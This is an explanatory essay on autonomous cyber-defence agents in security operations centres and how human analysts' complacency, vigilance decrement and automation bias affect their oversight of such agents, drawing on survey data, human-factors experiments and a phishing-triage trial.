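# Autonomous cyber-defence agents and human attention: complacency, automation bias and oversight

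## Defensive security agents and the people who rely on them

A defensive security agent is software that pursues a security goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. It may investigate a warning about a company's network, dismiss it as harmless, cut a computer off from the network or patch a flaw, often before any person has looked. Most such agents work alongside a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Organisations adopt agents because attacks move fast and skilled staff are scarce. But staff who used to search the records themselves now mostly read the agent's summaries, and they are likely to miss its mistakes if they stop looking closely.

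### Alerts, and why most of them are harmless

Hubbard (2026), writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, explains that every SOC does roughly the same five things: collect data, detect threats, triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to real threats. The data are mostly logs, in which laptops, servers and mail systems record who logged in and which programs ran. Detection software compares the logs with rules, and a match produces an alert. Triage is the initial sorting of alerts into those that need action and those an analyst can close. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work.

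An alert means only that some event matched a rule. Attackers try to look like ordinary users, so a rule broad enough to catch them catches ordinary users too. Sometimes a rule works as intended and the event is still harmless, as when an alert reports an outdated program that the company keeps because an old machine needs it. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the alerts of one working SOC. According to Ndichu and colleagues' account of the study, only about 0.01% of the SOC's daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

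Real attacks are so rare among alerts that triage is hard even for very good software. If a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and only one is real, a classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts will typically flag the real attack and about 100 harmless alerts, so only about one warning in a hundred is right. Statisticians call the failure to expect this the base-rate fallacy. More importantly for oversight, a program that closed every alert unread would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and so would an analyst who approved every closure without reading it.

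Real attacks can also be far apart. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, found that the median organisation receives about 100 alerts a day. If the 0.01% rate held there, a true attack would turn up about once in a hundred days, but that rate comes from a single site and may not apply. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor, which put the share of alerts that are never investigated at 55%. Only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Dropzone has an obvious interest in that finding, but it does explain why a SOC manager would want an agent, since without one, often nobody would read the alert.

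### Playbooks, assistants and agents

Security operations centres (SOCs) used playbooks to automate parts of their work long before they had agents. A playbook is a fixed list of steps for one kind of alert. Analysts follow some playbooks by hand, and others run as code. For example, a coded playbook might text an employee when a login comes from a new country, then lock the account if the employee doesn't answer within 15 minutes. The fixed steps make a playbook predictable but useless in situations its author did not foresee.

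An assistant answers questions. An analyst can ask it to summarise a month of logins or explain an obscure command, and then decides what to ask next.

An agent chooses its own next step. Given a goal, it queries one record and uses the result to choose the next query. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) defines an agent as software that perceives its environment and plans and executes purposeful actions to achieve its goals, and calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher". The idea came out of a NATO research project that ran from 2016 to 2020. Kott had in mind machines such as self-driving vehicles, where no human defender would be on board and malware might have cut the link to a remote one.

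For some years, autonomous cyber-defence agents were confined to the laboratory. Researchers trained them in simulated networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes over many rounds of play. The agents could block addresses, isolate machines or restore them to a clean state, but Oesch, Austria and colleagues wrote in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice". Most of the agents that SOCs have since begun to buy are instead large language models connected to security tools.

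Whether a system is an agent is separate from how much autonomy it has, meaning how much it may decide and do before a person approves. Even an agent with no authority to act chooses which records to read, which shapes what the analyst sees.

### One login at three degrees of autonomy

Suppose Dana runs payroll for a company in Leeds. Her calendar shows a conference in Lisbon from Tuesday to Friday. At 22:10 on Wednesday, her laptop connects from an IP address in Lisbon and somebody signs in with her correct password. This triggers an alert, because a rule flags any foreign login outside working hours.

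The agent retrieves Dana's login history, finds the Lisbon trip in her calendar and messages her in the company chat to ask whether the login is hers. (Dropzone's software also checks calendars for travel and asks employees about suspicious logins over chat, according to a SANS Institute product briefing.) Within a minute it receives the reply "yes, all fine". The agent also retrieves a record that does not fit, showing that Dana's phone collected her mail from an address in Leeds at 22:05. It lists this with the other evidence and classifies the login as harmless.

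If the agent is only allowed to make recommendations, the analyst sees the alert in the queue with a summary and a suggestion to close it. Nothing happens until the analyst acts. In principle, the analyst still has to do the whole investigation, but now sees the agent's answer before starting.

If the agent needs approval before it acts, the analyst sees a request with approve and reject buttons. The agent has already investigated the alert and will close it if the analyst approves. The analyst only has to judge whether the evidence supports the proposal, and the quickest way to respond is to click a button. A harsher proposal would look the same. If the agent had classified the login as an attack, it would have asked to isolate the laptop and lock Dana's account, and a possible thief could have stayed active while the analyst hesitated.

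If the agent acts and reports afterwards, the alert closes at 22:12 and never enters anyone's queue. The analyst sees it later, if at all, as one line among several hundred closures. The analyst still has to choose which closures to reopen, reverse the bad ones and adjust what the agent may do, but gets no on-screen prompt to do so. Letting the agent act first saves time, which matters because some attacks call for a response within seconds. But, as Kott also argues, an agent able to change a system can harm the computers it defends.

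Formal scales of autonomy divide this range more finely. None of these three arrangements specifies whether the agent does its own goal-setting, which means choosing intermediate goals and priorities in pursuit of an aim that people gave it. For example, the agent might decide whether to spend the night on foreign logins or on unpatched servers.

### The analyst and the employee

Dana is in fact at home in Leeds. She flew back early and believes the laptop is in her suitcase. A thief in Lisbon, who had watched her type her password in a café, has the laptop and typed the reply to the agent's question.

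Two people in very different positions could have stopped this. One is the analyst, who knows the agent exists, has access to the evidence and is paid to check it. An analyst who misses the Leeds record has failed at an assigned task, and a manager can measure the failure, train the analyst to avoid it or assign the analyst fewer cases.

Dana is an ordinary user whom the agent protects. She does not supervise it and may never have heard of it. She sees only its effects, such as a chat message or a locked screen, and on this night she sees nothing. Yet she knows she is not in Lisbon, the one fact that settles the case. Kott describes the human operator as "a friendly agent with a particularly important role" and treats other people who deal with the computers as part of the environment. That is a reasonable way to design software, but it leaves out how much a SOC learns from people like Dana.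 In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey of 444 practitioners with sponsorship from the security vendor Horizon3.ai, Crowley (2026) asked what triggers a response from the SOC. Users' reports came in at 77% and automated alerts from the central log system at 78%. If Dana assumes that the company's software would have noticed a missing laptop, she may not open the suitcase until morning.

### Names for the errors

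A false negative is an attack that the software classifies as harmless, as happened here, and a false positive is a harmless event that it classifies as an attack. The same alert could come on a night when Dana really is in her hotel, finishing the payroll run. If the agent classifies her login as a theft and isolates the laptop, that is a false positive, and the salaries go out late.

Other terms describe what a person does with the verdict. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the analyst never looks into the Lisbon login because the agent marked it harmless. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the analyst approves the isolation of Dana's laptop while she works in the hotel. Approving a wrong closure is an action, but it results in a missed attack, so it makes more sense to count it as an omission error.

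Three further terms describe why the person went wrong, and people often run them together.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals the longer they watch for them. The analyst would have noticed the phone in Leeds in the first hour of a shift, but misses the same line in the sixth, after a long run of harmless summaries. This can happen even when no security agent is in use. Ndichu and colleagues define a related, broader quantity for SOC work, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is an analyst's accuracy in classifying alerts after time t on shift. However, because so few alerts in the queue are real attacks, overall accuracy can stay close to perfect while the detection of attacks falls sharply.

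Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, the analyst closes Dana's alert without opening the evidence because the agent has been right for weeks. Light checking may be sensible for a failed login on a meeting-room display, but not for a laptop that can reach the payroll.

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. Here the analyst does open the evidence, reads the line about Leeds, and assumes the agent must have allowed for it. The log records the same click whether the analyst was complacent or biased, but the two problems need different remedies. Making people open the evidence helps with complacency but not with automation bias, because the biased analyst has already read it.

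### Use and trust in late 2026

Published figures for the share of SOCs that already work this way range from 6% to 67%, and companies that sell security products paid for all of them. Splunk surveyed 650 chief information security officers (CISOs) for its 2026 report, and 6% had fully deployed agentic AI in security operations, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In a survey that the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint published in October, 25% of security teams were actively using agents in defence, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within two years and 20% had no plans (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). Dropzone's figure for autonomous investigations, published in November, is 39%. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 67% of respondents reported agentic AI somewhere in their security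 tools.

Much of this spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. "Fully deployed" is a much stricter standard than "being used", and Darktrace suspects that some respondents misidentify the kinds of AI they own. Perhaps a quarter to two fifths of organisations make serious use of agents, though this estimate is very uncertain. Looser use of AI is much more common. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow, which leaves 43% using them with no agreed procedure for checking the output.

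Security leaders' interest in agents exceeds their trust in them. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), a vendor's poll of 100 security leaders, 84% agreed that agents should do first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. One of Flashpoint's respondents said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." In Darktrace's survey, 74% are limiting the autonomy of AI in their SOC until its outputs become easier to explain, which is odd given that 89% of the same respondents say they have good visibility into its reasoning.

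Darktrace also asked respondents how much autonomy AI has now. 13% said it only recommends actions, 70% said it acts with human approval, and 14% said it can act independently. In by far the most common arrangement, then, safety depends on the analyst's judgement before approving an action. Answers varied by role. Among CISOs, 18% said that AI can act independently and 5% that it only recommends, compared with 9% and 27% of threat analysts. Darktrace attributes this to executives overestimating how advanced their deployments are. The two groups may also simply work for different organisations, since the published figures do not pair executives with their own analysts.

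## Predicting how attention changes as automation does more

Most predictions about security analysts who approve an agent's proposals come from research on people in similar positions. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied radar operators, then pilots, control-room crews and many students in flight simulations. Their work gives good reason to expect analysts to miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent takes over more of the job. The evidence on how large that share will be is much weaker, and researchers still disagree about whether experienced professionals behave like the students.

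### Watching for rare signals

British airmen on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His clock test, published in 1948, reduced the job to watching a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps. Observers watched for two hours and responded whenever they saw the pointer jump twice the usual distance, which it did occasionally.

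According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review, the accuracy of Mackworth's observers fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Later experimenters found the same vigilance decrement in a wide range of tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. If analysts behave like Mackworth's observers, most of the loss comes early in a shift, and the sixth hour need not be much worse than the second.

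It is natural to assume that the observer gets tired and stops seeing the signals. Often something else happens. Signal detection theory separates two things that a simple count of misses mixes together: how well a person can tell signals from harmless events (sensitivity), and how much evidence the person wants before raising the alarm (the response criterion). Sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals the person reports, F is the share of harmless events the person wrongly reports, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Take an analyst who flags 84% of attacks and 16% of harmless events at the start of a shift. That gives a d′ of about 2. An hour later the same analyst flags 69% of attacks and 7% of harmless events, and d′ is still about 2. The analyst can distinguish the two as well as before, but has become more reluctant to speak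 up.

Many vigilance experiments show this pattern, possibly because people start out expecting more signals than there are and adjust as they learn how rare signals are. This adjustment would be sensible, and rest would do little to reverse it. Real losses of sensitivity seem to occur mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or the observer has to hold a lot in memory. Alert triage can have all of these features, so analysts may suffer from both problems.

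Attention also depends on the content of the job. Observers miss more signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout. An analyst who investigates alerts may therefore lose less attention over time than one who approves a fast stream of tidy summaries. However, *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats the effect of complexity as unresolved, because adding displays made the decline worse in other experiments.

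### Steady automation and competing tasks

Unlike Mackworth's observers, the forty subjects in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had automation to help them. They played a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the subjects were supposed to catch.

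For some subjects, the share of malfunctions that the automated routine detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, subjects with constant automation detected substantially fewer of its failures than those with variable automation. Some of the constant routines had low detection rates, so high reliability alone can't explain the result. People seem to settle into a way of working with a machine that behaves consistently, while changes in its behaviour seem to keep them monitoring it.

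When monitoring was the only task, subjects caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They became complacent only when other tasks competed for their attention, unlike people in the clock test, who got worse even with nothing else to do. Analysts nearly always have such competition, since they handle several investigations, chat messages and a growing queue at once. A security agent may also behave steadily for months and then change abruptly, after an update or when attackers switch methods, by which time its supervisors have settled into a routine.

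### Missed events and wrong instructions

In a 1999 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated trips of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do.

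The students faced 100 events. The aid failed to report six of them, which could lead to omission errors, and gave wrong instructions on another six, which could lead to commission errors. Skitka and her colleagues told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although accurate gauges were on the same screen. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it.

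By those averages, users with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If mistakes on those 12 had been twice as harmful as mistakes on the others, the aid would have done more harm than good. In security the ratio can be far greater, because a missed intrusion may cost thousands of times as much as a needless phone call to an employee.

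### Higher degrees of automation

Skitka's students either had an aid or didn't, but machines can also vary in how much of a job they do. Researchers describe this variation by dividing the work into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher if the machine covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

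In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction that as the degree of automation (DOA) rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people cope worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The prediction rests on their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

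For each experiment, the group ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how people performed, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Tau averaged +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when people had to do the task by hand after the automation broke down, and −0.29 for situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing at the moment. These averages show how consistently each measure rises or falls with automation but not by how much, so nobody can use them to estimate how many more attacks an analyst would miss.

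The trade-off looked steepest in six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the other four did not measure how people coped with a breakdown. It would be unwise to base a deployment decision on that figure, although if it is right, it is a serious warning about moving from an agent that lays out the evidence to one that proposes closing the alert.

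The type of failure also matters. In the breakdowns the group analysed, the automation stopped and people had to take over. A security agent that mistakenly closes an alert about a real attack keeps running, so the analyst gets no signal to take over. People may also perform poorly after a breakdown because they are out of practice, rather than because they were inattentive.

Most of the data came from students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts on realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They found no loss of situation awareness at higher degrees of automation and concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

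Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the software that guided the operators through their procedures kept working, and working software should help people deal with a broken valve. They add that the study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. The objection about the valve seems right, and it makes the study much weaker evidence against the model. Evidence for the model is still missing, however, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to real workplaces an open issue.

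More automation may not make the job feel easier. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload. They describe earlier findings on where drivers look as mixed, with some researchers reporting many more glances away from the road and others not finding them. The students in Skitka's study also rated the task equally difficult with and without the aid. A manager therefore can't infer much about analysts' attention from how busy they say they feel.

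### Why people check less

One explanation is that people have limited attention and shift it from the task the machine is handling to the tasks it isn't. This fits the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that complacency disappeared when subjects had nothing else to do. It fits Skitka's experiment less well, because students who had the aid should have had some attention to spare for the joystick but steered no better than students without the aid.

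Another explanation is misplaced trust, where people think the machine is better than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. But misplaced trust can't fully explain the errors, because Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. It is unclear whether the more trusting students made more errors, because the table of correlations in Skitka's report contradicts the text around it.

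People may also feel less responsible when a machine shares the work. A similar effect among people is called social loafing, in which they put in less effort in a group than alone. In one experiment that Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals at spotting brief flashes on a screen. Among the students who flew with the aid, those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of the wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they filled in that questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

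Skitka's second experiment tested responsibility more directly by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But the pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals. This looks like social loafing, but limited attention could explain it too, because the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

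Finally, people may check less because checking is not worth the effort. In the annotation experiment, participants were less likely to correct the AI when correcting it took extra work. Under this explanation, unlike the others, the person may be right to check less.

All of these can be true of one analyst in one shift, but they call for different remedies. A lighter workload won't help an analyst who thinks the agent is infallible, and an analyst who has no time to look won't benefit from better information about the agent's errors.

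### When less checking is sensible

A reviewer should check an output when the chance of an error times the loss averted exceeds the cost of checking. In symbols, check when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss that a check would avert on average if it is wrong, and C is the cost of the check. L is usually smaller than the full damage, because a check doesn't always find the error. If a reviewer finds 80% of errors and each undetected one costs £10,000, L is £8,000.

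Say a check takes five minutes and costs £4 of an analyst's time. For failed logins on a meeting-room display, the agent wrongly closes one alert in 10,000, and checking a wrong closure would avert £1,000 of losses. The expected benefit of a check is 10p, which is less than it costs. For Dana's payroll laptop, the agent wrongly closes one alert in 1,000, and checking a wrong closure would avert £50,000 of losses. The expected benefit is £50, so these closures are worth checking every time.

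If the agent becomes ten times more reliable on payroll laptops, the expected benefit of a check falls to £5, which only just justifies the effort. After another tenfold improvement, the benefit is 50p, and a sensible analyst stops checking. An observer who saw only the falling number of checks might call this complacency without working out how much checking the agent still needs.

The same calculation casts some doubt on the student experiments. Checking the gauges took very little effort because they were on the screen, but students taking part for course credit also had very little to lose from a mistake. Following the aid may have been a reasonable choice for them, even if it was a poor way to fly.

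The rule is harder to apply in a real SOC than on paper, partly because the company and the analyst have different values for L and C. The company loses £50,000 if a thief gets into the payroll. The analyst may lose nothing that anyone can trace, but spending five minutes on each check could leave them with the fewest closed alerts on the team that day. An analyst who follows the rule using their own values can therefore check less than the company needs.

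Another difficulty is that people learn p by checking, so an analyst who has stopped opening the evidence will not notice when the agent gets worse. Some checks are therefore worth more than the simple rule implies, because they also show whether the estimate of p still holds. It can make sense to check a few meeting-room logins even at a loss of £3.90 each.

Attackers make prediction harder because they can learn which failures people overlook, unlike a faulty gauge in a flight simulation. For example, a thief who discovers that the agent dismisses alerts about foreign logins whenever the employee's calendar shows a trip can target employees who are travelling. Errors then become more likely in the cases that look safest, and last month's error rate becomes a poor guide to this month's.

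### Ten thousand decisions

An improving agent can make people worse at catching its errors and still leave fewer errors uncaught. If an agent makes N decisions with error rate e, and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the number that nobody catches is

N × e × (1 − c)

The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
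| Agent's error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 500 | 50 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 400 | 20 |
| Errors not caught | 100 | 30 |
| Chance that a given error gets through | 20% | 60% |

The reviewer now catches half as large a share of the errors, and any given error is three times as likely to get through. But the number of uncaught errors has fallen from 100 to 30. Even without a reviewer, the newer agent would let through 50, half as many as the older agent with a careful reviewer.

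In the table, a reviewer who opens all 10,000 cases catches one error per 25 cases with the older agent and one per 500 with the newer one. That rarity might cause the reviewer's attention to slip. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a smaller share of signals as signals become rarer, so the catch rate should fall with a better agent, though the size of the fall, from 80% to 40%, is a guess.

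Fewer uncaught errors are good news only if the errors are equally serious, and in security they are not. For example, ten of the older agent's 500 errors might be missed attacks and the other 490 false alarms. (Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts is more than most SOCs would see, but it keeps the numbers whole.) If the newer agent is better only at recognising harmless events, its 50 errors still include the same ten missed attacks. The reviewer catches eight of them with the older agent but only four with the newer one, so the number of attacks that get through rises from two to six, even though total uncaught errors fall by 70%.

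At a 40% catch rate, the newer agent would be at least as safe only if it missed no more than three attacks itself. Overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether it does, so anyone weighing a fall in human attention against an improvement in the agent needs separate error rates for attacks and harmless events, and ideally for more and less damaging attacks as well.

### Whether experts are immune

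In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, so the findings from students in a flight game may also apply to professionals. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Skitka's second experiment gives slightly more hope for training. Some students received ordinary training, some were told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how people come to make them. Out of six wrong instructions, the group with ordinary training followed 3.84 on average, and the group told to verify followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The group taught about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the group with ordinary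 training. That was still 43% of the wrong instructions, and these students missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Because training reduced one kind of error without preventing it, the conflict with the 2010 review is smaller than it first appears.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a current AI system in front of them. In each round, they did half of the images under time pressure. The AI generally improved their accuracy, but the study also found an automation-bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which an expert's correct estimate became wrong after bad advice from the AI.

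That is far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, but the two figures measure different things. The pathologists' rate counts only reversals of correct judgements, so it leaves out experts who were wrong alone and stayed wrong with the AI. It could also be too high, because people who repeat an estimate after two weeks sometimes change their minds anyway, and the experiment had no second round without AI to show how often that happens.

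Pathologists with more experience, and those with more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an analyst's confidence in an approved closure is a doubtful sign of its quality. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Stronger evidence for the experts comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Ziadeh and Knoche examined why researchers contradicted one another about explainable AI, meaning systems that show people the reasons for their recommendations. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Their count is slightly imprecise, since the list of nine includes one study twice and their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

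The studies found less automation bias when experts worked on tasks from their own field. Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. Three studies had experts do something close to their real jobs and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. The four studies that found none also used experts on tasks from their own field.

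Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who have no reason to examine the recommendations carefully. This is plausible, and it is a reason to be less confident that the students' error rates apply directly to a SOC. But it is far from showing that experts are immune. There are only seven studies, and expertise, motivation and familiarity with the task all changed together in them, so nobody can tell which one protected people. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked participants to predict the future, which is harder than judging something that has already happened. A study that found no bias may also have been too small to detect it.

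An analyst has some of the protection that Ziadeh and Knoche describe, because the analyst trained for cases like Dana's login and the result matters to people the analyst works with. But the analyst trained to investigate alerts, not to review an agent's investigation. A person can be very good at finding signs of a stolen laptop in mail logs and have little practice in noticing that someone else has explained the evidence away in a summary.

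Errors are also much more common in the experiments than they would be with a good agent. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, because researchers need errors to measure how people respond to them. If a security agent wrongly closes one alert in several thousand, an analyst might work for weeks between errors. Vigilance research predicts that people, expert or not, will catch a smaller share of errors when they are that rare, so a short experiment with frequent errors would overstate how well analysts do.

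## What happens to security analysts who work with AI

Several research groups have studied people doing security work with AI, including professional analysts. The AI usually made them faster and, when it was right, more accurate. There is much less evidence about what analysts do when the AI is wrong. The best evidence comes from a Microsoft trial of a phishing agent. Among the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared, analysts who saw its verdicts missed nearly three times as many as analysts who worked without it.

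### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails to the SOC each week. Some are phishing, an attempt to trick the reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file, but most are newsletters and other ordinary mail. Microsoft's agent closes the reports it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to an analyst.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent's effect on 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono works for Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in a good result, but the figures that look worst for analysts' attention also come from Bono's tables.

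Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious and could not go back to change an answer. Every email came with a folder of evidence, including a screenshot, the full text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the agent had flagged as malicious came first.
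- The blind group (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts and without knowing that an agent had sorted them.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 real emails used in the trial, so Bono added seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the agent's outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. To make a false negative, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a phishing email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation from a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 notice could get the explanation written for a real one.

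Each analyst's queue contained two seeded errors. One of the five emails the agent flagged as malicious was harmless, and one of the 20 it cleared was malicious. Bono told the aware group that "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct. Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, and the top tenth earned $85 while most people earned $35.

### More attacks found per minute

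Bono estimates that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Bono took the aware group's results on the flagged emails, assumed that the agent would close all the others, and compared this with the control group's work on the full queue. Nobody in the trial worked with the agent this way. For the 6.5 figure, Bono also assumed that the agent makes no mistakes and that 11.8% of reported emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the agent makes errors at the rate found in the trial's queues, the figure falls to about 3.1.

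That is still a large gain, but most of it has little to do with how analysts think. Bono attributes 83% of it to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Nearly nine in ten reported emails are harmless, so anyone who can skip those will find attacks faster.

The shorter queue also cut false alarms. Only 42% of the emails that the control group called malicious were malicious. In Bono's calculation, that share rises to 88% with the error-prone agent and 100% with a perfect one.

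The share of attacks found is less reassuring. The control group found 79%, and analysts would find 88% with a perfect agent but 70% with the error-prone one. After an adjustment for analysts' experience, the nine-point drop shrinks to four points and is not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the agent's speed does not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because a trial of this size could easily miss a real drop, and Bono set out to ask whether the share would stay within a narrow band, such as three points, of the share found by manual work.

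Bono's table of working times appears to have the wrong units. It gives the control group 1.9 seconds per malicious email, 2.4 seconds per harmless one and 56.9 seconds for the "full corpus". Five emails at 1.9 and 20 at 2.4 come to 57.5, so the last figure is the time for a whole queue, and the units are almost certainly minutes. If so, aware analysts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one. Their total of 50.5 minutes was not significantly shorter than the control group's.

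Bono takes the extra time analysts spent on malicious emails as a sign that they were not simply accepting the agent's verdicts without checking them. The order of the emails could also explain it, because most of the malicious ones came first in the aware group's queue, when people were still learning the task.

### Attacks that the agent had cleared

Each queue contained one phishing email that the agent had wrongly cleared. About 26 of the 56 aware analysts (46%) missed it, compared with about 9 of 52 (17%) in the control group. These are omission errors. Commission errors hardly differed between the groups. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of aware analysts also called it malicious, compared with 48% of the control group, who had not seen the verdict.

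The table converts the trial's figures into how often each group called an email malicious.

| Agent's verdict | What the email was | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Phishing | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious | Phishing | 83% | 54% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 35% | 14% |

Analysts moved towards the agent's verdict in every row, and much further when the verdict was "not malicious". Moving towards "not malicious" made them miss more attacks but raise far fewer false alarms. For the emails that the agent cleared, d′ (the measure of how well people tell attacks from harmless events) comes to about 1.3 in the control group and 1.2 in the aware group. So the aware analysts could tell the two apart about as well as the control group, but wanted more evidence before calling a cleared email malicious.

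Part of the asymmetry probably comes from how suspicious analysts already were. Nearly half of the control group thought the wrongly flagged emails were malicious anyway, so a false "malicious" verdict often matched what people already believed. A false "not malicious" verdict contradicted what five in six would have concluded alone, so it could mislead many more analysts.

Analysts also had reason to trust "not malicious" verdicts more, because Bono had told them that only 5% of these were wrong, compared with 20% of "malicious" ones. But the scoring gave them no reason to check one kind less than the other. A correct answer was worth four points on a phishing email and one on a harmless email, so checking a "not malicious" verdict was worth an average of 5% × 4 = 0.2 points, and checking a "malicious" one was worth 20% × 1 = 0.2.

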